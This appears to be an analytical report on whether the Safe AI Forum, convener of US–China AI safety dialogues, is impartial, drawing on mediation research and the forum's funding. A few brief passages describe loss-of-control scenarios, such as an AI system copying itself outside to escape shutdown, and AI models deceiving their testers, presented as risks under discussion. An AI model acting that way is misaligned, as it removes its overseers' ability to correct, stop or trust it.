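# Perceived impartiality of Western AI-risk organizations that convene US–China scientist dialogues

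## The dialogues, their organizers and what impartiality means

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where Chinese and Western computer scientists, joined by specialists in law and policy, discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), an American non-profit, runs them. Five meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. At the end of each meeting, the participants sign and publish a consensus statement.

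The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) commits itself in *Our mission* to global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks". FAR.AI, the research group that organized the first meeting, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that the purpose included preventing worst-case outcomes up to human extinction. So the organization that invites both sides has said what it thinks the danger is before the discussion begins. A scientist who considers that danger remote may doubt that such a host can run the discussion fairly. One could answer that hardly anyone would organize the discussion unless they were worried about the danger.

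### Unofficial talks between rivals

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of private citizens from rival states, who speak for themselves and not for their governments. In the early 1960s John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned scholar, began to gather people who were close to power but did not make the decisions. He steered them away from bargaining and towards treating the conflict as a shared problem, and used the method on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Peter Jones, who runs such dialogues from the University of Ottawa, tells this history in CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021). The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the label around 1980, reasoning that if official diplomacy was Track One, everything unofficial could be Track Two.

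In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Jones regrets the word "diplomacy" and insists that participants in Track Two dialogues are not diplomats. He notes that officials have long distrusted them, citing the Logan Act of 1799, in which the US Congress made it a crime for a citizen to deal with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence a dispute with the United States. Separately, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

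The convener, or organizer, of a dialogue is the body that raises the money, sets the agenda, invites the participants and runs the meeting. A facilitator guides the discussion. The press release for the first IDAIS meeting, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), credits four scientists with convening it, while FAR.AI reported that it "organized and facilitated" the event. By the definitions used here, FAR.AI was the convener, and the four scientists are better called founders.

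Outside observers count IDAIS as Track II. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, does so, as does *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). But IDAIS fits the label only loosely. Interviewed for To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy*, Jones described Track II as neither secret nor public and distinguished it from "Track Three", open meetings aimed at advocacy, though he added that the boundaries are elastic. IDAIS participants talk behind closed doors, as is ordinary in Track II, but then publish a statement, which looks more like advocacy. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai they also took the statement to officials or policymakers. SAIF therefore both hosts a private conversation and sponsors a public appeal, and people expect more even-handedness in the first role than in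 the second.

### Two kinds of danger

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as cyberattacks or biological attacks. A gang that has a model break into a hospital's network is misusing it, because the model does what the gang wants. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer, for example if a system copies itself onto outside computers and its operators cannot shut it down.

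*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) places an IDAIS line about "risks from misuse and loss of control" alongside the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed to at a 2023 summit in Britain. The declaration also names both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, so these are concerns that the organizers share with governments. People still disagree, often sharply, about how likely loss of control is and how much attention it deserves relative to other issues.

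The choice between the two also has a political side, because misuse has a culprit who may have a nationality, while an accident with a runaway system need not have one. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) suggested avoiding discussion of military applications because people tend to think about national security in zero-sum terms. They contrasted military applications with accidents "that might affect everyone". Fynn Heide went on to co-found SAIF and now leads it, so the guide is useful evidence of how at least one of the organizers thought at the start. But it is not a SAIF document, and its two other authors worked at a separate think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

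### The five meetings and the bodies behind them

Four scientists founded the series, two of whom work in China and two in North America. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

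The details of the first four meetings below come from the press releases and IDAIS's own list of past dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Those of the fifth come from *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report by Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute. The "red lines" of the Beijing meeting are things that AI systems must never do or be built to do.

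| Date | Place | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation | A common warning about extreme risks and a call for global coordination |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | SAIF, with the Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | SAIF, with the Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness and how to enforce the red lines |
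| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | SAIF, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Misuse: cyberattacks and biological attacks |

Some published details of the meetings are unreliable. IDAIS dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is the date of the press release, which places the event "earlier this month". FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), dates the Venice meeting to 6 to 8 September, one day shorter than in IDAIS's list. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, the site of the British government's summit, but the meeting was held at Ditchley.

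Concern with extreme harm describes the organizers' view better than concern with loss of control alone. In London (the last row of the table), the participants wrote almost entirely about criminals and terrorists with AI tools, and mentioned loss of control near the end as one of the broader risks ahead. But misuse had been in the statements since Ditchley, and the concern with extreme harm has stayed constant.

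SAIF is a US non-profit that works to promote international cooperation on extreme AI risks, chiefly by running IDAIS. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit founded in 2022. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley with affiliates at other universities, to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a university programme that helps decision-makers develop regulation and technical standards for the most advanced AI. According to Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*, its leaders are Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist.

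SAIF and FAR.AI are separate organizations with close ties. Heide and Conor McGurk built SAIF inside FAR.AI as a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning that it operated under the legal status of an established charity. FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025) that the separation was complete, but another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates it to the second half of 2024. The two organizations say they have "overlapping missions" and remain in contact, and Gleave sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

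The co-hosts, too, have mostly come from an existing circle. Russell's centre was a partner at Ditchley. The chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the Ditchley statement, and his academy co-hosted the next meeting. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Trager signed statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai before his Oxford programme co-hosted London. None of this is improper, since a host naturally looks for partners first among people it knows. But it makes the participation of a co-host, Chinese or Western, weak evidence of how an outsider would view SAIF.

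### Impartial, but not neutral

In this report, "impartial" and "neutral" have different meanings, although they are close to synonyms in everyday speech. An impartial convener treats the participants even-handedly, whether or not it has a view on the subject. A neutral convener has no view on it, or at least voices none. A chairman who has no opinion about AI but lets one delegation speak for twice as long as the other is neutral but not impartial.

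Working mediators are familiar with the opposite case. Ozell Sutton, in the interviews collected by Civil Rights Mediation, said "I am not neutral to injustice", and that he was neutral in the sense that he didn't take sides. Another mediator, Bob Hughes, said he would not join a party even if he thought its position fair, because that side would gain one more person and nobody would be left to mediate.

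Jones advises facilitators to be impartial but not neutral. Guest and colleagues, who repeat this advice, take it to mean that facilitators should treat participants fairly but express any strong views they hold. They also warn that facilitators should be open about their motives, because trust suffers when unexpected motives come out later. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) lists impartiality, but not neutrality, among its fundamentals. Usage varies, though. According to *The ethics of neutrality in international mediation* (2025), the conventional view is that a mediator's legitimacy rests on neutrality, but the word there means absence of bias and equal distance from the parties, which is close to what "impartial" means here. A critic who calls an organizer "not neutral" may therefore mean either that it is partial or that it expresses a viewpoint, and on Jones's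 account only partiality is a fault.

SAIF is not neutral. Heide and Gleave signed the Ditchley statement alongside the people they had invited. Guest and colleagues even consider it a harmful outcome of a dialogue if participants focus too much on the benefits of powerful AI and too little on the risks, whereas a neutral host would have no preference.

It is harder to judge whether SAIF is impartial, and Jones's advice does not settle the question. Guest and colleagues drew on handbooks that deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, and were unsure how far the advice on trust would apply to AI. There is also no professional code to check a convener against. Jones notes that the field has no agreed standards for preparing third parties, most of whom learn through a long apprenticeship.

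A more basic difficulty is that Jones was advising facilitators, not conveners. If a facilitator voices an opinion in the room, participants can contradict it immediately. A convener's opinion may have influenced the choice of subject and the invitations months earlier, and the people who would have contradicted it may not have been invited. Jones also holds facilitators to a fairly strict rule on substance, which is to help the parties develop their own proposals and not to supply solutions. Applied to conveners, that rule would let SAIF hold any opinion about AI, as long as the recommendations in the statement are the participants' own.

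Guest and colleagues wanted dialogues to be non-partisan and also "correctly seen as" non-partisan, and an organizer can be one without the other. Evidence on how organizers are seen is scarce. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview that Yao gave to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2025, just after the Shanghai meeting. He said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms and that Shanghai was well placed to become a hub for safety governance. Jin quotes nothing from him about SAIF, so the article doesn't show whether he sees it as impartial. A signature on a consensus statement shows that the signer accepts the text. It is only weak evidence that the signer trusts the host, since people will sign a text they agree with for a host they merely tolerate.

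### Three ways to be partial

A convener can be partial towards a country, a view of the risk, or the interests of its funders. It may be partial in one of these ways but not in others.

Most people think first of partiality towards a country. It would show in who gets to speak, whose conduct is on the agenda and whose language the final text is in. Some suspicion comes from an organizer's origin alone. Katsoris, in *Does Nationality Influence Neutrality?*, examines how a mediator's nationality can affect how the parties and their communities perceive that mediator. Jones concedes that Track II as a field became "elite-driven and Western-oriented", though he thinks this is changing quickly.

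The evidence on whether IDAIS appears impartial is mixed. The Ditchley statement was published in English and Chinese, and Chinese institutions co-hosted two of the five meetings. But SAIF is an American organization, and in June 2025 FAR.AI announced that it had held a conference in Washington with RAND and other American policy institutes, where topics included national defence and semiconductor export controls. US chip controls are aimed largely at China. A Chinese scientist who knew that FAR.AI's chief executive sat on SAIF's board might therefore doubt that IDAIS is impartial. This is a guess, not evidence that anyone in China has had such doubts.

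Partiality towards one view of the risk divides people differently from national partiality, because the disagreement is within each country rather than between the two. A Chinese and an American researcher who both fear loss of control may find SAIF scrupulously fair, and may be right about their own treatment. Those with a grievance are the uninvited researchers in either country who think the fear is overblown or care more about jobs or surveillance. Guest and colleagues argued for a narrow scope because participants who had to cover every possible harm would have time only to skim each one, and other risks could have their own dialogues. This seems a sound reason, up to a point, for holding a narrow meeting, but it doesn't justify presenting the resulting statement as the opinion of Chinese and Western scientists at large.

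Partiality towards funders is the hardest kind to detect. A convener is partial to its donor only where it would have chosen differently with someone else's money. If the two sincerely believe the same thing, the money may change nothing. Outsiders can almost never observe whether it did, so they judge by who the donor is. Guest and colleagues told organizers to look for non-partisan foundations, meaning chiefly those without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the other countries at the table. This test guards against partiality towards a country but not towards a view of the risk, so a foundation that gives money solely to reduce extreme AI risk would pass it.

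Reducing one kind of partiality can increase another. An organizer who keeps the discussion on accidents that would hurt everybody, and off military uses, avoids a dispute between the two countries but makes the meeting depend more on the organizer's own view of the danger. Inviting sceptics and defence experts would reduce that dependence but would probably revive the dispute.

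## When people believe a third party that has a view of its own

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a mediator, a third party who helps rivals reach an agreement, needs to be unbiased. Oran Young argued in 1967 that a third party could be useful only if both sides saw that it had nothing to gain from helping either. Saadia Touval argued in 1975 that mediators are often biased and can still succeed. Much of the later work is about when a listener has good reason to believe what a third party says, a narrower question that matters for a convener such as SAIF. That work deals with wars, crises and peace talks, and applying it to AI dialogues is this report's own inference.

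### Why a pure peacemaker is hard to believe

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) begins with two warnings that each urged a leader to make a concession. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered that it wouldn't, and a war followed. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Galtieri dismissed the warning because Haig sympathized with Britain and would have issued it whether or not he believed it, while Milosevic believed the Russians because they leaned towards Serbia and had no motive to exaggerate NATO's resolve. He notes that another scholar doubts that Russia was still on Milosevic's side.

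Kydd then builds a model of such warnings. Two sides are dividing something. The first is content with what it holds. The second might fight for more, depending on how costly it would find the fighting, and only the second side knows that cost. The game has four steps:

1. The mediator learns something about the second side's willingness to fight, for instance from its own research or from intelligence. The first side doesn't know what the mediator has learned.
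2. The mediator tells the first side either that the second will probably fight or that it probably won't. Talk is free, so the mediator can lie.
3. The first side decides whether to believe this and proposes a division.
4. The second side accepts the proposal or fights.

In Kydd's illustration, the prize is worth 1. The first side holds 0.6 of it and would win a fight 40% of the time. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the second side would rather fight than accept the remaining 0.4. The mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time, so it is poor but still useful.

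Suppose the mediator has learned that the second side is probably bluffing. With these figures, Kydd's formulas imply that if the mediator reports the bluff and the first side believes the report, the first side offers 0.50 and the chance of a fight is 20%. If the mediator gives a false warning instead and the first side believes it, the offer rises to about 0.58 and the chance of a fight drops to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about avoiding a fight will therefore give the same warning whether it has learned that the second side is probably bluffing or that it really is ready to fight. The first side can work this out in advance, so it learns nothing from the warning and has no reason to act on it, even when the warning is true.

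The first side can believe the mediator if the mediator cares enough about what that side gives away. On the same figures, and if a fight would hurt the mediator as much as it would hurt the first side, the mediator has to care about the first side's share at least 78% as much as that side does. Above about 138%, the mediator would care so much that it would suppress warnings the first side needed to hear.

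The argument would apply to AI roughly as follows. A convener tells an American scientist that Chinese institutes will not accept common safety tests unless American companies open their own models to inspection. If the convener wants an agreement above all else, it would have said this whether or not it was true, so the American can discount it. The same message would carry more weight from a colleague known to be very protective of American companies' secrets.

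Kydd doesn't claim that warning one side about the other is a mediator's most important job. Mediators also make proposals, shape agendas, flatter people and offer rewards. A mediator also needs information of its own. If it only passes on what the second side told it, the second side will bluff to the mediator just as it would have bluffed to its rival. Fey and Ramsay likewise conclude that a mediator without independent information adds nothing to direct talks, whatever its bias. Mediators in AI seem to have the same disadvantage, since an organizer that knows a foreign laboratory mainly through the scientists it invites can add little to what those scientists can say themselves.

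Other models give mediators without a favourite more credibility. Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, but his neutral mediator wants a settlement somewhere between the two sides' positions, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care where the settlement falls. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues start from Kydd's model and add a penalty for lying. They argue that mediators from democracies face a larger penalty because a free press is more likely to uncover deception. That would favour an American or British convener, though less so in closed meetings, where reporters cannot learn who told whom what.

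### Vouching for the other side

Third parties also reassure people who mistrust each other, besides urging concessions. Reassurance is the closer parallel to an AI dialogue, where participants from each country may wonder whether the other country's laboratories would keep to a limit they had accepted.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side is serious about restraint, and the convener then reports that it is. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how often the convener would say the same about a side that was not serious. In 100 such situations, the other side would be serious in 30, and this example assumes that the convener would vouch for it in all 30.

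- If it would vouch for the other 70 as well, the listener hears the same report 100 times and it is right 30 times. The chance stays at 30%.
- If it would wrongly vouch half the time, the listener hears the report 65 times (30 plus 35), and the chance rises to 30/65, or about 46%.
- If it would wrongly vouch one time in ten, the listener hears it 37 times (30 plus 7), and the chance rises to 30/37, or about 81%.

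This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The new chance is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *f*), where *f* is the rate of wrong vouching.

In practice the listener has to guess *f*. Suppose she thinks the convener is equally likely to be careful, and wrong one time in ten, or to vouch for everybody. Then *f* averages 55%, and the report raises her estimate only to about 44%. A careful convener whom people half suspect of vouching for everybody loses most of the benefit of being careful. But a report that the other side is *not* serious lowers her estimate to zero in this example, because the convener never says that about a serious side. Kydd mentions earlier models by Randall Calvert and Marissa Myers with a related result, that advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias.

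In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) gives a different reason for a convener to be careful than he did in his earlier model. In the 2005 model, two sides each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Trustworthy players want to cooperate if the other does, and untrustworthy ones want to take advantage. The mediator knows something about how each has behaved before, and privately tells each whether the other is trustworthy. If they meet only once, the mediator has a reason to be honest with both only if it is "exploitation averse", meaning it would rather see no deal than see either side cheat the other.

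An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a working agreement is worth 10 to the mediator, no agreement 0, and an agreement that one side betrays minus 20. The mediator then expects to gain from vouching for a doubtful party only if the chance that the party will keep its word is above two-thirds. If the mediator instead considers a betrayed agreement no worse than no agreement, so that both are worth 0, it expects to gain from vouching whenever there is any chance of success. Such a mediator will vouch for everybody, so its word is worth nothing, like that of the convener in the first case above.

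A mediator who only wants cooperation fails in both of Kydd's models, but bias has opposite effects in them. When the task is to persuade one side to give something up, a mediator who favors that side does it best. When the task is to reassure both sides, a mediator who favors one can be honest with that side about its rival, but not with the rival about that side, because the mediator would like the rival to lower its guard. Kydd considered the failure of mediators who only want cooperation his most counterintuitive result, and he found no mention of it in what practitioners write.

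The Northern Ireland talks do not fit the result perfectly. Kydd quotes George Mitchell, the American senator who chaired them, as assuring the parties that his only interest was to be helpful to them and their people. Taken literally, that should have made him useless for building trust, yet the talks ended in the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Perhaps nobody took him literally, or perhaps he succeeded by means other than vouching.

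In a second version of the trust model, the mediator works on one dispute after another until someone it vouched for cheats, after which nobody hires it again. The fear of losing future work can then keep a mediator honest if it is mildly biased or wants only agreement, but not if it is strongly biased. Kydd contrasts Bill Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who would have triumphed if he succeeded and was unlikely to get another chance, with Scandinavian countries that specialize in mediation and have a reputation to protect.

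SAIF looks more like the Scandinavians, because it runs a series of dialogues and needs the same people to come back. But the discipline in Kydd's model depends on cheating being discovered. A company that trained a system across one of the red lines might hide it for years, and a convener that had vouched for the company would keep its reputation in the meantime. The scientists in the dialogues also don't control what companies and governments do, so a convener could judge the scientists correctly and still be wrong about their country.

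### What the experiments and the civil-war data found

Peter Carnevale and Sharon Arad tested how people actually react to a mediator, rather than modelling what a calculating listener would believe. Carnevale and Choi describe the experiment in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*. University students negotiated with the help of a mediator that was really a computer program. The experimenters varied whether the students expected the mediator to lean towards them or their opponent, and separately whether the settlements it recommended were balanced or one-sided.

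What mediators recommended mattered more than which side students expected them to favour, and students rated mediators who made even-handed suggestions as the fairest. Students also thought an unfavourable proposal fairer if it came from a mediator they had expected to be on their side, an effect the experimenters called "cushioning". A mediator they had expected to favour the opponent became more acceptable to them by making balanced proposals, which the experimenters called "fairness pays".

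This is encouraging for a convener with a reputation for bias. Carnevale and Choi give the historical parallel of Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, who mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966 although his country was closer to India. He made sure the press covered both sides equally and alternated whose name came first. But the students could see and judge every recommendation, whereas guests at a dialogue can't see how the organizer chose whom to invite, and fairness they can't see probably does less to improve its reputation.

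Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from civil wars. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) summarizes his own studies, which found that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements in internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003. He argues that governments fear rebels will exploit any recognition they win, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator from the government's camp. He also found that, in peace agreements since 1989, biased mediators were better than neutral ones at securing terms such as power-sharing, the return of civilians and security guarantees from outsiders.

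These studies measure whether mediation works, not whether it is fair. Svensson points out that mediators on the government's side tend to bring about amnesties for the government, which may make peace easier but also let people who abused human rights go free. Citing this research to show that bias does no harm would not answer a critic who asks whether SAIF is impartial.

Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, describes Burcu Savun's 2008 distinction between absolute bias, which is a mediator's closeness to one side taken alone, and relative bias, which takes its relations with both sides into account. Savun argued that relative bias matters more for the outcome. On this view, a mediator with strong ties to both sides is less of a concern than one with moderate ties to one side and none to the other. Menninga's own study covers civil-war mediation from 1989 to 2005,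 almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only when the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil wars from 1975 to 2004, similarly found that international organizations did better when their member states supported both sides than when the members had no interest in the conflict.

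If that carries over to AI, the choice of co-hosts matters more than the convener's neutrality. SAIF and a Beijing institute hosting together would be closer to Menninga's balanced team than SAIF alone, if the institute has a real say in the meeting. No Chinese institution co-hosted the Venice and London meetings, so the balance there would have to come from the Chinese founders.

All of these comparisons share a weakness, because nobody assigns mediators to conflicts at random. Parties tend to call for mediation in the disputes they can't settle alone, so mediated conflicts are harder than average. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators, and that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. His support for the second claim is qualitative, so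 it doesn't overturn Svensson's statistics, but the two plainly disagree. Parties also choose which mediators to accept. According to the working paper *Biased Mediation*, a game-theoretic study, parties with a lot of private information accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too great, and that mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. Data on actual mediations would then leave out candidates so biased that one side refused them.

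The same selection weakens any judgement of SAIF by its guests, since scientists who declined an invitation or never received one might think otherwise.

Svensson also describes how a mediator can look partial without intending to. When Norway tried to mediate between Sri Lanka's government and the much weaker Tamil Tigers, it supported the Tigers' capacity to take part in the peace process, so people saw it as more partial to the rebels than to the Sinhalese majority. But treating both sides exactly alike would have risked undermining the weaker one. An American convener that works especially hard to make Chinese scientists feel welcome could meet the same suspicion in Washington.

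### Trust through ties

Some mediators earn trust because they come from within the conflict. Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, call such a person an "insider-partial", in contrast to the "outsider-neutral", the detached professional familiar in industrial societies. Their main case is the conflict in Nicaragua between the Sandinista government and the Indian leaders of the Atlantic coast. Mediation there depended on *confianza*, a personal trust that rested on the mediator's ties to the parties before, during and after the talks. Mehuron (1991) reports in *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* that Lederach was the only foreigner on the 1988 mediation team.

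Kydd's model of repeated dealings explains why this can be rational. An insider has to go on living among the people he advised, so he faces consequences for lying that a visiting diplomat does not. Insiders also know things that an outsider would struggle to find out. Svensson found that insiders raise the chance of a settlement, but he adds that they tend to pick the easiest conflicts, which may explain part of their success. Wehr and Lederach recommend teams with both insiders and outsiders, because outsiders bring an objectivity that insiders lack.

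Within IDAIS, the description fits the founders better than SAIF. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have long careers and many colleagues in China and will still be there after any given meeting, as Bengio and Russell will be in North America. A Chinese computer scientist who trusts the invitation may well do so because Yao's name is on it. SAIF is an insider among researchers who worry about extreme risks, but not in most of Chinese science or most of the American national-security world. Wehr and Lederach wanted to pair insiders with a detached outsider, but SAIF shares the founders' concern, so a team that bridges the two countries can still include nobody who is detached from the cause.

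### How far the comparison holds

In all this research, bias means favoring one party. SAIF is committed to a view of the risk and to international cooperation, neither of which favors China or the United States. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee 2013) treats a mediator's impartiality and its own interest in the dispute as separate factors, a distinction that is needed here. In Kydd's terms, SAIF would probably count as *unbiased*, because it seems not to mind which country gives up more as long as the danger falls. This would make it less credible, because listeners ignore an unbiased mediator who wants an agreement.

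An organizer's conviction about AI risk mainly affects the claims that participants can check best, while its wish for cooperation mainly affects those they can check least. A computer scientist who is told that AI models can deceive the people who test them can read the experiments and make up her own mind, but she has much less evidence for judging whether colleagues in Beijing or California are serious about restraint. Officials who read a consensus statement afterwards are in a worse position, since most of them can't evaluate the science either.

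The settings also differ greatly. Haig and Chernomyrdin carried messages between governments that could start or stop a war. At IDAIS the two sides talk to each other directly, and neither can commit its country to anything. A participant who wants to know whether a Chinese colleague is serious can ask in person. The convener's word probably matters more outside the room, when the convener is persuading someone to come or describing the other side to officials who were not present. Success is also harder to define. The civil-war studies can compare talks that produced an agreement with talks that failed, but all five IDAIS meetings ended in a published statement, so the same comparison is impossible.

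The trust model transfers best, and what it implies for SAIF depends on whether SAIF would rather have one country's laboratories hold back than neither's, which outsiders would have to ask it directly. A convener might regard one-sided restraint as worse than no agreement, because the side that cheats gains a lead and everyone else has a false sense of safety. It would then have good reason to warn each side honestly about the other. But a convener who thinks that every laboratory that slows down makes the world a little safer might prefer one-sided restraint to none, and would be tempted to vouch for both sides whatever he knew. Kydd thought this preference would be rare among mediators, but it may be fairly common among people who fear runaway AI more than they fear a foreign rival, and they can hold it in good faith. SAIF's stated mission of minimizing extreme risks is compatible with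 either attitude. An American official who suspected that SAIF preferred one-sided restraint to none would have a rational ground for discounting its assurances about China, even if he believed that it had never favoured China, and a Chinese official could reason the same way about its assurances concerning the United States.

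## The organizers' mission, money and Western base

Few outsiders will get to ask SAIF what kind of restraint it would settle for, so most will judge it by its mission, its funders and where it holds its meetings, which they can look up.

The mission has two halves. Safe AI Forum wants coordination that reduces extreme risks, and also coordination that "ensures the benefits of AI are shared by all". In practice it works mostly on the risks. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a notice from a programme that places trainee researchers with AI safety organizations, gives three examples of projects a trainee might join at SAIF:

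- proposals for Chinese and Western institutions to align their safety tests or recognize each other's, which could mean comparing risk thresholds, test methods and reporting formats
- procedures for serious AI incidents, such as reporting standards, communication channels, joint investigations and crisis protocols
- studies of whether technical tools, such as monitoring computing power, could make international commitments credible

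All of these go beyond hosting, and none is about sharing benefits. SAIF develops the kind of proposals that its guests discuss and sometimes endorse. For example, the Shanghai statement called for red lines that outsiders can verify, and another version of MATS's *Safe AI Forum* says that SAIF offers trainees research on verifying AI agreements. The same notice describes SAIF researcher Isabella Duan as working on "building consensus" about loss of control and extreme misuse.

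According to Jones, a facilitator may hold opinions but not supply solutions. A convener with its own research programme will find it hard to avoid supplying them. However, in Kydd's account, a mediator is useless without information of its own, and research is one way for SAIF to get some.

### Leaving FAR.AI

FAR.AI ran the Ditchley meeting itself and, as SAIF's fiscal sponsor, was legally responsible for the meetings in Beijing and Venice. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) cites the Beijing and Venice meetings as examples of FAR.AI's own work for global cooperation.

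FAR.AI's two dates for its separation from SAIF probably mark the start and end of one handover. A donor made a grant to SAIF's own legal entity in 2024, but the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) profile *Fynn HEIDE* (2025) still described SAIF as a sponsored project of FAR.AI in late April 2025. If so, the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was the first SAIF ran as a fully independent charity.

According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, both teams had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and Adam Gleave joined SAIF's board to provide continuity and "strategic guidance". The board of an American charity normally appoints the chief executive and approves the budget, so a seat carries real authority, though only one vote. Gleave presumably brings the same opinions about AI to both jobs, though he doesn't represent FAR.AI on SAIF's board.

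How far this separates convening from advocacy depends on the kind of advocacy. The two organizations hold similar views on the dangers of AI, and FAR.AI's public position is fairly mild. It brought more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts to London in March 2026, six weeks before the IDAIS meeting there. *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, its account of the event, warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the institutions and standards needed to oversee them, a concern that many people who don't fear runaway AI would share.

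The separation between FAR.AI and SAIF is more useful when the subject is relations between the United States and China. FAR.AI can hold a conference in Washington on national defence and chip exports, as it did in June 2025, without SAIF's name on it. But Gleave signed each of the first four consensus statements, so Chinese participants are likely to know him as someone who takes part in the dialogues.

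Whatever distance the new charity put between SAIF and FAR.AI, SAIF's own staff also sign the statements. IDAIS lists Heide as a signatory to all four, and three of his colleagues signed with him in Venice.

### Who pays

SAIF has three known donors. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists two grants to SAIF for work on AI policy, which Open Philanthropy files under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

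Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's list of grants includes his $500,000 for IDAIS, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a larger sum for SAIF as a whole. The third donor is the Packard Foundation, a general-purpose American foundation, which records two one-year grants in its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

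| Donor | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Undated | $1,167,513 (two grants) | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $580,000 (recommended) | General support of SAIF, through FAR.AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

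These sums total about $2.7 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for 43% of it, Tallinn for 40% and Packard for 17%, so about five-sixths of the money comes from donors who fund a great deal of work on the risks of advanced AI. Packard, however, supplied almost half of the $950,000 that donors gave specifically for the dialogues. The total could be too high, since the fund warned that some of the grants it recommended in 2024 might not go through.

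Unlike Tallinn's other sum, the $580,000 was awarded through a competition among applicants. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organization, Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator, and the fund's software calculated the amounts from these judgements. Evaluators on the main track recommended nearly all of SAIF's money, and those on two smaller tracks, for fairness and for freedom, recommended none.

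The $500,000 for IDAIS came from a kind of grant that nobody applies for. A committee of Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters looks for groups that could serve its priorities, which Tallinn and one of the advisers wrote.

A donor who works like this has little need to interfere afterwards. There is no public evidence that Tallinn chose a subject or a guest for IDAIS. But a convener that considered extreme AI risk a distraction would probably not have got this money, however well it ran meetings. The donors' views may therefore affect which dialogues exist more than how SAIF behaves.

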